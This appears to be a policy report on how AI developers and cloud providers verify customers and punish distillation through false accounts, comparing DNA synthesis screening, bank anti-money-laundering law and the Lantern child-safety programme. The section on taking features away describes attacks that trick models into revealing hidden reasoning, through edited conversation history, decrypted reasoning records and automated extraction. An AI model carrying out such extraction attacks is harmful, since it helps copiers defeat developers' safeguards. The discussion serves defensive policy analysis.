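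Any such test also requires agreement on what a supplier should have stopped. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that an IGSC working group found this difficult when it built a set of test sequences, because definitions of risk are ambiguous. A newer industry body has since sorted 1.1 million sequences by risk.

### Does one careless supplier undo the rest?

Gammack thinks one supplier's failure can undermine everybody else's work, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says much the same. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule. IFP rejects the rule for DNA suppliers, arguing that a buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen takes a risk with every order.

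IFP's own model is more detailed, but a stripped-down version shows what the disagreement turns on. Let d be the chance that a randomly chosen supplier refuses a dangerous order, and s the chance that a refused buyer is out of the game for good, because he gives up or the police find him. If he otherwise keeps trying, his chance of eventually getting the order is

(1 − d) ÷ (1 − d(1 − s))

Suppose that screening, where it exists, works 90% of the time. With 80% of suppliers screening, d is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

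| Share of suppliers that screen | Buyer's chance if refusal has no consequences (s = 0) | Buyer's chance if half of refusals end the attempt (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% |

If a refused buyer faces no consequences, the pessimists are right, and even universal screening only delays him. But if refusals often lead to a report and an investigation, partial coverage is worth having, and each additional supplier that screens helps more than the last. IFP's fuller model follows the same pattern, with almost no benefit from patchy screening and rapid improvement once coverage passes 50% to 60%. This is why IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030.

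The results in the second column also depend on the buyer not knowing which suppliers screen. If he can look this up, he will go to one that doesn't screen. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of careful suppliers, although such lists would bring those suppliers customers. The same objection applies to AI companies that publish their sign-up standards for others to match. They would do better to publish the minimum that everyone meets without revealing who falls short.

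### Making screening a condition of research money

In 2010, the US government asked suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their orders for warning signs, but its guidelines were not legally binding, according to Mother Jones' *The DNA of Deadly Pathogens Is Easy to Obtain*. In April 2024, the White House tried using research funding to get suppliers to screen. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from suppliers that followed its rules.

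Suppliers simply declared that they complied, and according to IFP, later tests found that some screened badly. The condition still changed behaviour, even abroad. At least one German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects this kind of commercial pressure to spread screening further than diplomacy would.

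The framework had barely taken effect on 5 May 2025, when President Trump ordered his staff to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they took eighteen months. In the meantime, suppliers didn't know what to prepare for. Eleven days before a stricter federal standard was due on 13 October 2026, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

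The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Federally funded scientists must buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that NIST has tested. NIST will also send test orders to suppliers. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

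This fixes the worst defect of the 2024 version, that nobody checked the suppliers' declarations. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary practice to verification real progress, but he doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. The policy also has a drawback that follows from IFP's argument about secrecy. Scientists have to know which suppliers are certified, so other people can probably find out too.

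The policy still doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate version, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene suppliers screen orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for such a law (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Congress had not acted by mid-November, when NTI hoped it would do so early in its next session, so screening for private customers in the United States is still voluntary.

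### Banks and the threat of fines

Banks have had legal duties for half a century, and began to take them seriously after a fine in 1985. Fines have since become much larger. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to breaking US money-laundering law and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years, and three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. A legal duty didn't stop one of America's ten largest banks from neglecting its checks, but the law provided a way to discover the neglect and punish the bank, which no voluntary scheme can match.

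The effect on crime is harder to show. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. That figure leaves out any crime the checks deter, but it is a poor return on the $40.7 billion that American institutions spent on compliance in 2022. Banks also send the authorities far more reports than anyone can use, since they risk large fines for failing to file a report but none for filing a useless one. In a 2018 survey of large banks by their lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute, law enforcement contacted the median bank about only 4% or so of its suspicious activity reports.

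The same reasoning leads banks to drop customers. A small money-transfer firm may bring in a few thousand dollars a year in fees and expose the bank to a penalty in the millions, so closing the account is cheaper than investigating it. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many such firms, including Dahabshiil, which many Somali families relied on for money from relatives abroad. British banks closed about 45,000 accounts in the year to spring 2017 and over 343,000 in the year to spring 2022. Some belonged to criminals and many were unused, so the figures don't show how many honest people lost an account.

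An AI developer facing large fines for each missed abuser would probably behave the same way. It would refuse independent researchers, small resellers and applicants from unfamiliar countries before it hired anyone to investigate them. A negligence rule like Varian's would reduce the incentive to refuse them.

### Lantern

Lantern is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum does. The Tech Coalition, an industry group for online child safety, started Lantern in 2023 so that platforms could warn each other about child sexual abuse. A company that finds abuse acts on its own platform first. It can then share a signal, such as a web address, account details, or a hash that identifies a known image. Other members look for matches and decide for themselves what to do.

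The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* gives the kind of figures that the Forum has never published. Thirty-one companies belonged to the programme, and they shared 983,602 signals during the year. The report also names eight members that were not yet contributing regularly, including Cloudflare, Patreon and Zoom.

The outcome figures are more puzzling.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
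| Participating companies | 26 | 31 |
| New signals | nearly 300,000 | 983,602 |
| Accounts that members acted against | over 100,000 | 31,504 |

The 2024 figures come from Tech Coalition's *2024 reports*. Signals more than tripled, but action against accounts fell by about two-thirds. The type of signal may partly explain this, because fewer than 1% of signals in 2025 contained account information, and most were web addresses or hashes. The number of signals is a poor measure of results. The figures also don't show how many of these accounts the companies would have found without help.

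BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effect on human rights, worried most about companies acting on signals they hadn't checked. A signal loses context when it moves to another platform, and a mistaken one could shut an innocent person out of several services. BSR therefore wants each company to confirm a violation of its own rules before acting, much as Birch did with Alder's warning. Members don't have to act on a signal, but BSR warned that legal pressure might lead them to act on every signal automatically.

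Lantern also limits government involvement. Members agree to refuse direct contributions from officials and to disclose within 14 days any government attempt to influence or access the database. By contrast, US agencies have promised AI developers intelligence about foreign actors who copy their models. That may help identify who is behind a copying campaign, but banned customers might reasonably wonder whether the suspicion came from the developer or the government.

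Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review* reports that three financial institutions, which can see payments that platforms can't, joined Lantern in 2025 after a pilot on abuse committed for money. AI developers could easily adopt a similar arrangement, with card companies helping them deal with resellers that open accounts in bulk.

### Comparison with AI access

| | DNA suppliers | Banks | Lantern members | AI developers and clouds |
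|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm recognise a bad order? | Often, from the sequence | Rarely, from a single payment | Usually, if the image is already known | Rarely, from a single request |
| Where can a refused buyer go? | About 200 gene suppliers, or a benchtop machine | Another bank, cash or informal channels | Platforms outside the programme | Resellers, rival models and open models |
| Who bears most of the harm? | The public | Victims of crime, and the bank if it is fined | Children | The developer, for copying; the public, for most other misuse |
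| Who can see that a firm has stopped checking? | Nobody routinely, until NIST begins its tests | Government examiners | The Tech Coalition, for sharing but not for quality | Exporters, for some overseas data centres; otherwise hardly anyone |

DNA suppliers can judge an order by its contents more easily than AI companies can. A gene from smallpox looks different from a gene for a fluorescent protein, whoever orders it, so a supplier can approve most orders quickly and investigate the rest. Requests from someone trying to copy a model look like requests from a data analyst, and a cloud provider sees only how many chips somebody rents. AI companies therefore have to rely much more on knowing the customer, but their customers are also harder to know. Someone who orders genes usually has a laboratory and a list of publications, while a person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot may have neither.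 A check that costs $1.18 for a scientist could cost the same for a chatbot user and reveal almost nothing.

AI companies, like banks, look for patterns across transactions that each seem innocent. But banks can spend far more per customer, and they can sometimes freeze stolen money, whereas nobody can recover answers that someone copying a model has already downloaded.

Refused buyers in all these industries can turn to other suppliers. A dangerous DNA order may require only a few parcels, which the supplier can't recall. Someone copying a model needs access for weeks, which gives the developer time to notice and cut off the access, so partial coverage is more useful against copying than the DNA record suggests. But a covert reseller that loses an account can easily open another, so s in the formula is close to zero, and refusing the same people repeatedly will mostly slow them down.

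Two decades of voluntary screening by DNA suppliers are a discouraging precedent for AI checks meant to prevent attacks on third parties, because a developer is in nearly the same position there as a gene supplier. The suppliers' poor record is a poor guide to checks against copying, which developers have their own reasons to stop.

Lantern is also a misleading precedent for AI developers. Its members compete for users, but none gains commercially when a rival removes child abuse material. When AI developers warn each other about attempts to copy their models, they also protect their own prices. Companies can also agree much more easily on what to remove when the material is illegal almost everywhere.

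Visibility is the easiest of the four to improve, because the DNA researchers have already shown how. With the developers' permission, an auditor could apply for accounts at each company using invented businesses and false documents, and count how many it gets. The auditor could tell each company its own result and publish only the total. The DNA researchers' total, 36 out of 38, embarrassed the industry without showing people trying to evade screening which two suppliers to avoid. This would test only the checks at sign-up, so the auditor would also have to use some accounts suspiciously and see how long they stayed open.

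## How breaches have been punished

An auditor's count of the false accounts a company lets through has no effect unless someone is punished for the failures. So far, most of those punished have been outsiders who lied to get access. The companies whose weak checks let them in have faced little risk of punishment, except where export law applies.

### Closing accounts

The usual penalty is to close the account. OpenAI and Microsoft were already closing the accounts of suspected copiers in January 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. Almost two years later, ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported that OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace had risen significantly over the summer of 2026. The increase could be due to more copying,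 better detection, or both.

Bans have not stopped the copying. Anthropic found that when it banned an account in a reseller's network, a new one replaced it, within hours according to Just Security. Copiers can also change targets quickly. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and few companies could finish an investigation in that time.

A ban costs the reseller money, because a replacement account needs another phone number, another card and perhaps another face for an identity check. Suppose that a replacement account costs $30 and brings in $10 a day. It makes a profit if it survives for more than three days. If the developer takes two weeks to notice the account, the reseller collects $140 on an outlay of $30, but if the developer notices in two days, the reseller loses $10. At $30 per account, 10,000 bans a week would cost resellers about $16 million a year in total.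 They could pass much of that on to their customers, so a developer probably gains more from banning accounts faster than from banning more of them.

### Taking features away

A developer can also restrict access to what copiers want. In October 2026, Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history and separated its models more strictly from one another (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Both changes make it harder to trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning.

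OpenAI made similar changes in its GPT-6.2 models. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra's. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, though OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* notes that the company used six attacking models, which adapted to the responses they got.

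It is less clear how much losing access to the exact reasoning hurts a copier, who can still collect ordinary answers. OpenAI trained one student model on exact reasoning and another on the summaries customers normally see. After the first stage of training, the student trained on exact reasoning usually did better at cybersecurity tasks. After a further stage, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and it fell behind with less. So the reasoning is worth protecting, but losing access to it wouldn't stop a determined competitor.

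Withdrawing a feature also takes it away from honest users, such as programmers who used to edit earlier turns of a conversation.

### Cutting off known customers

Some customers lost access even though they had given their real names. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. These sales were legal. OpenAI said it served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it could enforce its protections. In June, OpenAI had suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation.

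This is a more serious penalty than closing a false account, because a subsidiary with contracts and software built on a particular model can't replace it as quickly as someone can open another account. But its parent may still get access through covert resellers. Anthropic never sold openly to Alibaba, yet it accuses the company of copying Claude through false accounts. OpenAI may therefore have given up a customer it could monitor without preventing covert use.

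Other cut-offs have little to do with deception. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to end access for Cursor, a popular AI programming tool. OpenAI knew who Cursor was, but Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, has an AI business that competes with OpenAI. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, whereas fraudsters get none.

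OpenAI's motives may still be mixed. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has admitted that xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs, so OpenAI could reasonably worry that a competitor who owned Cursor would see many answers from OpenAI's models. But acting on that worry would be a precaution against what Cursor's new owner might do, not a penalty for a false identity.

In August 2025 *WIRED* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had used Claude's programming tools in breach of Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to build competing products. OpenAI had used its own name. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. A company compiling statistics on access fraud should leave out both this case and the Cursor case, or it will count ordinary rivalry as abuse.

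### Naming the culprits

Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026. It accused Moonshot and DeepSeek again in September, so if its later reports are right, being named didn't deter those two much. According to OKDiario, OpenAI's November statement also attributes some attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

Naming the companies got governments' attention. Just Security reports that on 24 April the State Department told American diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about the three companies and sent Beijing a formal message. A name also helps other developers that have seen the same accounts without knowing whose they were. But a developer that publishes a name bears the legal risk if it is wrong, and companies have mostly kept their evidence to themselves. When Johnson asked OpenAI for more about its attribution to Moonshot, OpenAI declined "for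 security reasons".

### Going to court

Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen API keys is the clearest example of a developer or cloud provider suing over fraudulent access. Microsoft filed it in December 2024 against ten people it couldn't name. The court let it seize a website the defendants depended on, and Microsoft said the seizure disrupted the operation and set some members of the group against each other. By February 2025 it had identified four of the defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing to refer people to the police. The lawsuit helped Microsoft identify them, which closing accounts could not have done.

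Suing a company for distillation is harder than suing a group that broke in, as this one had. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) reviews the possible legal claims and cites no lawsuit by a leading American developer against the Chinese companies they have accused. He objects to calling distillation theft, because the copier gets only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. US copyright protects work by human authors, so a model's answers generally don't qualify, and collecting them doesn't copy the software that produced them. Patents don't fit either, because training on a model's answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method.

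The simplest remaining claim is breach of contract, since developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models. But a developer may have no contract with a laboratory that got the model's answers through a reseller and a data vendor. The developer would also have to show how much money it lost, and then perhaps collect damages in China. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a contract claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that copies public web pages, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts it didn't own. A court could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot's answers.

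Breaking the terms is not theft either. A subscriber who shares a password with her brother may also break them, and Sokhansanj points out that if every such breach were theft, the concept of theft would have no limit.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is more promising when the copier lied to sign up. It forbids using a computer without authorisation or exceeding the authorisation one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant had not broken this law when he took money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. The Court reasoned that the law depends on which information a person may reach, not on why he wants it. By that reasoning, a customer who signs up honestly and then trains a rival model on the answers probably hasn't committed computer fraud.

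Courts have, however, ruled against users who got around a barrier. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to extract protected records. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), another appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network address. A copier that opens new accounts after a ban seems to be doing something fairly similar.

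These cases give developers a legal reason to check customers, even if the checks stop few fraudsters. When a developer asks for identification and bans those who lie, a forged document or a replacement account is evidence that the copier knew it wasn't welcome. If anyone can sign up without giving a name, the copier has no barrier to get round and leaves no such evidence.

Facebook eventually won only about $80,000 in damages from Power Ventures. *Van Buren* suggests that companies can recover mainly technical losses, such as the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and a developer's lost sales may not count.

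Trade-secret law offers larger awards, but it protects only secret information that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. Sokhansanj considers *Compulife Software v. Newman* the best precedent for developers. In that case, an appeals court allowed a claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes that were individually public. He thinks the precedent doesn't apply to distillation, because the copier had allegedly taken much of a private database. Another lawsuit raised a trade-secret claim over jailbreaking, but the parties settled before the court decided it.

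Part of his argument is already out of date. He wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if copiers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. Independent researchers had extracted such reasoning early that month, though they didn't publish until August. In September, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had saved encrypted records of Claude's reasoning and got Claude to turn them back into readable text. A developer that encrypts its model's reasoning has plainly tried to keep it secret, so a claim over that reasoning is stronger than one over ordinary answers. The developer would still have to prove what each defendant obtained, and OpenAI concedes that the attempts it saw did not necessarily succeed.

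The best legal claim therefore depends heavily on how the copier got the answers:

| What the copier did | Contract | Computer fraud | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up honestly and trained a rival model | Good | Weak | Weak |
| Opened false accounts after a ban | Good, if the developer can identify the copier | Plausible | Weak |
| Used a stolen API key | Doubtful, since the thief may have accepted no terms | Good | Weak for ordinary answers |
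| Tricked a model into revealing encrypted reasoning | Good | Uncertain | Plausible |
| Bought transcripts from a data vendor | Weak | Weak | Weak for ordinary answers |

### What the US government has threatened

The US government can impose penalties that a developer can't, even on a company with no assets in the United States. Its mildest serious option is to add the company to the Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to ship it controlled goods. Under a 1977 law on economic emergencies, the president can go much further and block the company's property, which also stops Americans from doing business with it.

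The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, covers foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. The president must report them to Congress and choose at least five penalties from a list for each company, unless he waives them. The law requires a trade secret, so it has the same weakness as a private lawsuit. Sokhansanj worries that officials might stretch the definition to cover distillation, and that companies would then use the wider definition against ordinary competitors.

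The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would avoid this difficulty by dealing with model copying directly. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed it in April 2026. The government would have 180 days to determine which companies had copied American models and which ran networks of fraudulent accounts. It would publish their names and send Congress annual updates for three years. According to Just Security, a committee of officials would then vote on whether to add these companies and certain majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List. The president could also block their property.

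The resellers are a sensible target, since many copiers depend on them. The president's discretion is harder to judge. Just Security favours it because the president can bargain with a threat he can withdraw, but it also allows him not to act. In June 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of government departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A month later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations for large-scale copying would be "on the table" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*).

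The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, but it doesn't appear to have become law by early December. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November. The bill's supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

Some supporters of sanctions think the government doesn't need a new law. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes using existing powers to punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation. Officials could show that a company opened thousands of accounts under false names without having to prove what its model learned from the answers. This approach also wouldn't threaten American companies that train on each other's outputs under their own names.

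### Who is actually on the list

As of early December 2026, the US government doesn't appear to have sanctioned any company for copying a model. Zhou found no Entity List designation for copying by mid-October. The Commerce Department then seems to have added no one to the list until 23 November, since Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* dates the previous additions to October 2025.

In November, the department added Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, to the Entity List with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason as a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. The department didn't claim that any of them had done so. It will refuse applications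 for licences to supply them by default.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, doubts that blacklisting Megaspeed will have much effect. The department left out an additional designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's processors mostly come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the omission would matter mainly for weaker chips.

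Z.AI, one of the six developers that US agencies accused of large-scale copying in September 2026, had been on the Entity List since January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. The Commerce Department listed it for helping to modernise China's military. If the agencies' accusation is right, the listing didn't keep Z.AI away from American models. This isn't very surprising, because the list mainly restricts what suppliers can ship, and a company using a false account doesn't apply for a licence. A listing might hurt Z.AI by making chips harder to get, but it probably won't end distillation.

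China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations in the agencies' warning on 9 September, saying they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but its response doesn't address the false accounts.

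Alibaba has a better argument about procedure. The government may have good secret evidence against Apex, but a company can't easily answer an accusation about what it might do in future. Alibaba told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to clear its name (*Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*). The threat is credible, because in October a US judge ruled for Alibaba in a dispute over a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links, and blocked some of the restrictions.

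Industry groups have complained about the work that the model-theft bill would give American cloud companies. If the government listed DeepSeek, a cloud provider would have to find out which of its customers were DeepSeek's affiliates, including those that went by another name. Many American firms have also built products on Chinese models that anyone can download. If the government blocked DeepSeek's property, these firms would need to know whether they could keep using the models, hosting them or paying for support. Just Security supports sanctions but wants the government to allow time to wind down such arrangements and to issue general licences for harmless ones.

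### Companies that fail to check

All these penalties are for people who get access they shouldn't have. There appears to be no public record of an audit, suspension, expulsion or fine for weak customer checks, either within the Frontier Model Forum or under a cloud provider's contract to resell a developer's models. Confidential action can't be ruled out, because resale contracts are private and neither party benefits from announcing that fraudsters got through.

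The Forum would have trouble disciplining members, because the published terms of its agreement don't oblige them to check their customers. Members also disagree on whom to refuse. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under rules that ban distillation, while Anthropic refuses any company that is mostly Chinese-owned, wherever it operates. Google could therefore accept a Singapore subsidiary of Tencent that Anthropic would refuse, and neither would be breaking a common rule.

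Export law is the exception. In July 2025 Cadence, an American company that makes chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold to a military university that was on the Entity List but bought under another name, and some of the subsidiary's employees knew who the customer really was. Cadence sold neither computing power nor model access, but access verification is meant to prevent the same kind of failure. The authorities could punish Cadence because the law listed the university as a forbidden customer and made the seller responsible.

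Megaspeed may be the nearest equivalent among cloud companies, since the concern is about who ends up with the chips it buys. It announced on 12 November that it had hired an American law firm to verify its compliance, and the Commerce Department listed it eleven days later. According to Fakti, Bessent also publicly questioned how Megaspeed's supplier, Nvidia, oversees its customers, and Nvidia said it had set up a committee to monitor compliance with export controls. This is a minor consequence for Nvidia, since a committee costs it very little.

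### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

As the press describes them, these terms cover how a company supervises itself, and none requires it to establish who its customers are. An auditor might look at customer verification if the company counts it among its internal controls, but a company could leave it out of those controls and still keep its promise. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three largest cloud providers, were not among the six signatories.

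Deadlines for the auditors and the board reviews followed on 3 December. These are an improvement because outsiders can see whether a company has missed one, though they can't see whether its controls work. A company can appoint its auditor and hold its board review on time while still accepting forged passports. The Forum's agreement has no public equivalent of these deadlines.

### What a penalty would need

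A penalty is workable only if someone can check whether the duty was met. If a contract tells a cloud provider to take "reasonable steps" to know its customers, every failure is likely to lead to a dispute over what was reasonable. It would be better to require the provider to record who owns an account before its spending reaches $10,000 a month, and to keep the documents for five years. An inspector could then pick fifty accounts above that amount and check whether the records exist.

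The inspector shouldn't work for the provider's sales department or for a competitor. The invented businesses described earlier would test whether the provider notices false documents, which a review of its files might not show. The contract should set a pass mark, because even a careful provider will sometimes accept a good forgery.

Both the provider and its customers need a way to appeal. In *Working hard to undersanding working of api, openai blocks your access*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that OpenAI acted against his account for distillation when he was only trying to learn how the service worked. Outsiders can't verify this, and someone copying the model might say the same. But a provider penalized only for the fraudsters it misses will, like the banks, close accounts like his without investigating carefully. A reviewer who didn't make the original decision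 should be able to reopen the account, and inspectors should consider the provider's rate of mistaken bans.

The penalty also has to cost more than the provider gains by being careless, allowing for the cases that nobody catches. In the earlier example, Amazon kept $300,000 from a suspicious customer. If Anthropic discovers one such fraud in five, the total that Amazon forfeits when caught has to exceed five times the fee:

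$300,000 ÷ 0.2 = $1.5 million

Amazon might refuse to sign such a term, and Anthropic depends on Amazon too heavily to threaten to leave. A developer could more believably threaten something smaller, such as releasing its next model on that cloud two weeks late, or letting the provider sell only older models to new customers until the provider passes another inspection. For legal reasons, each developer should decide this separately.

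The penalty should depend on whether a provider fails the inspection, not on how many fraudulent accounts it reports. A provider penalized for each fraud it reports will look for fewer of them and stop warning its competitors.
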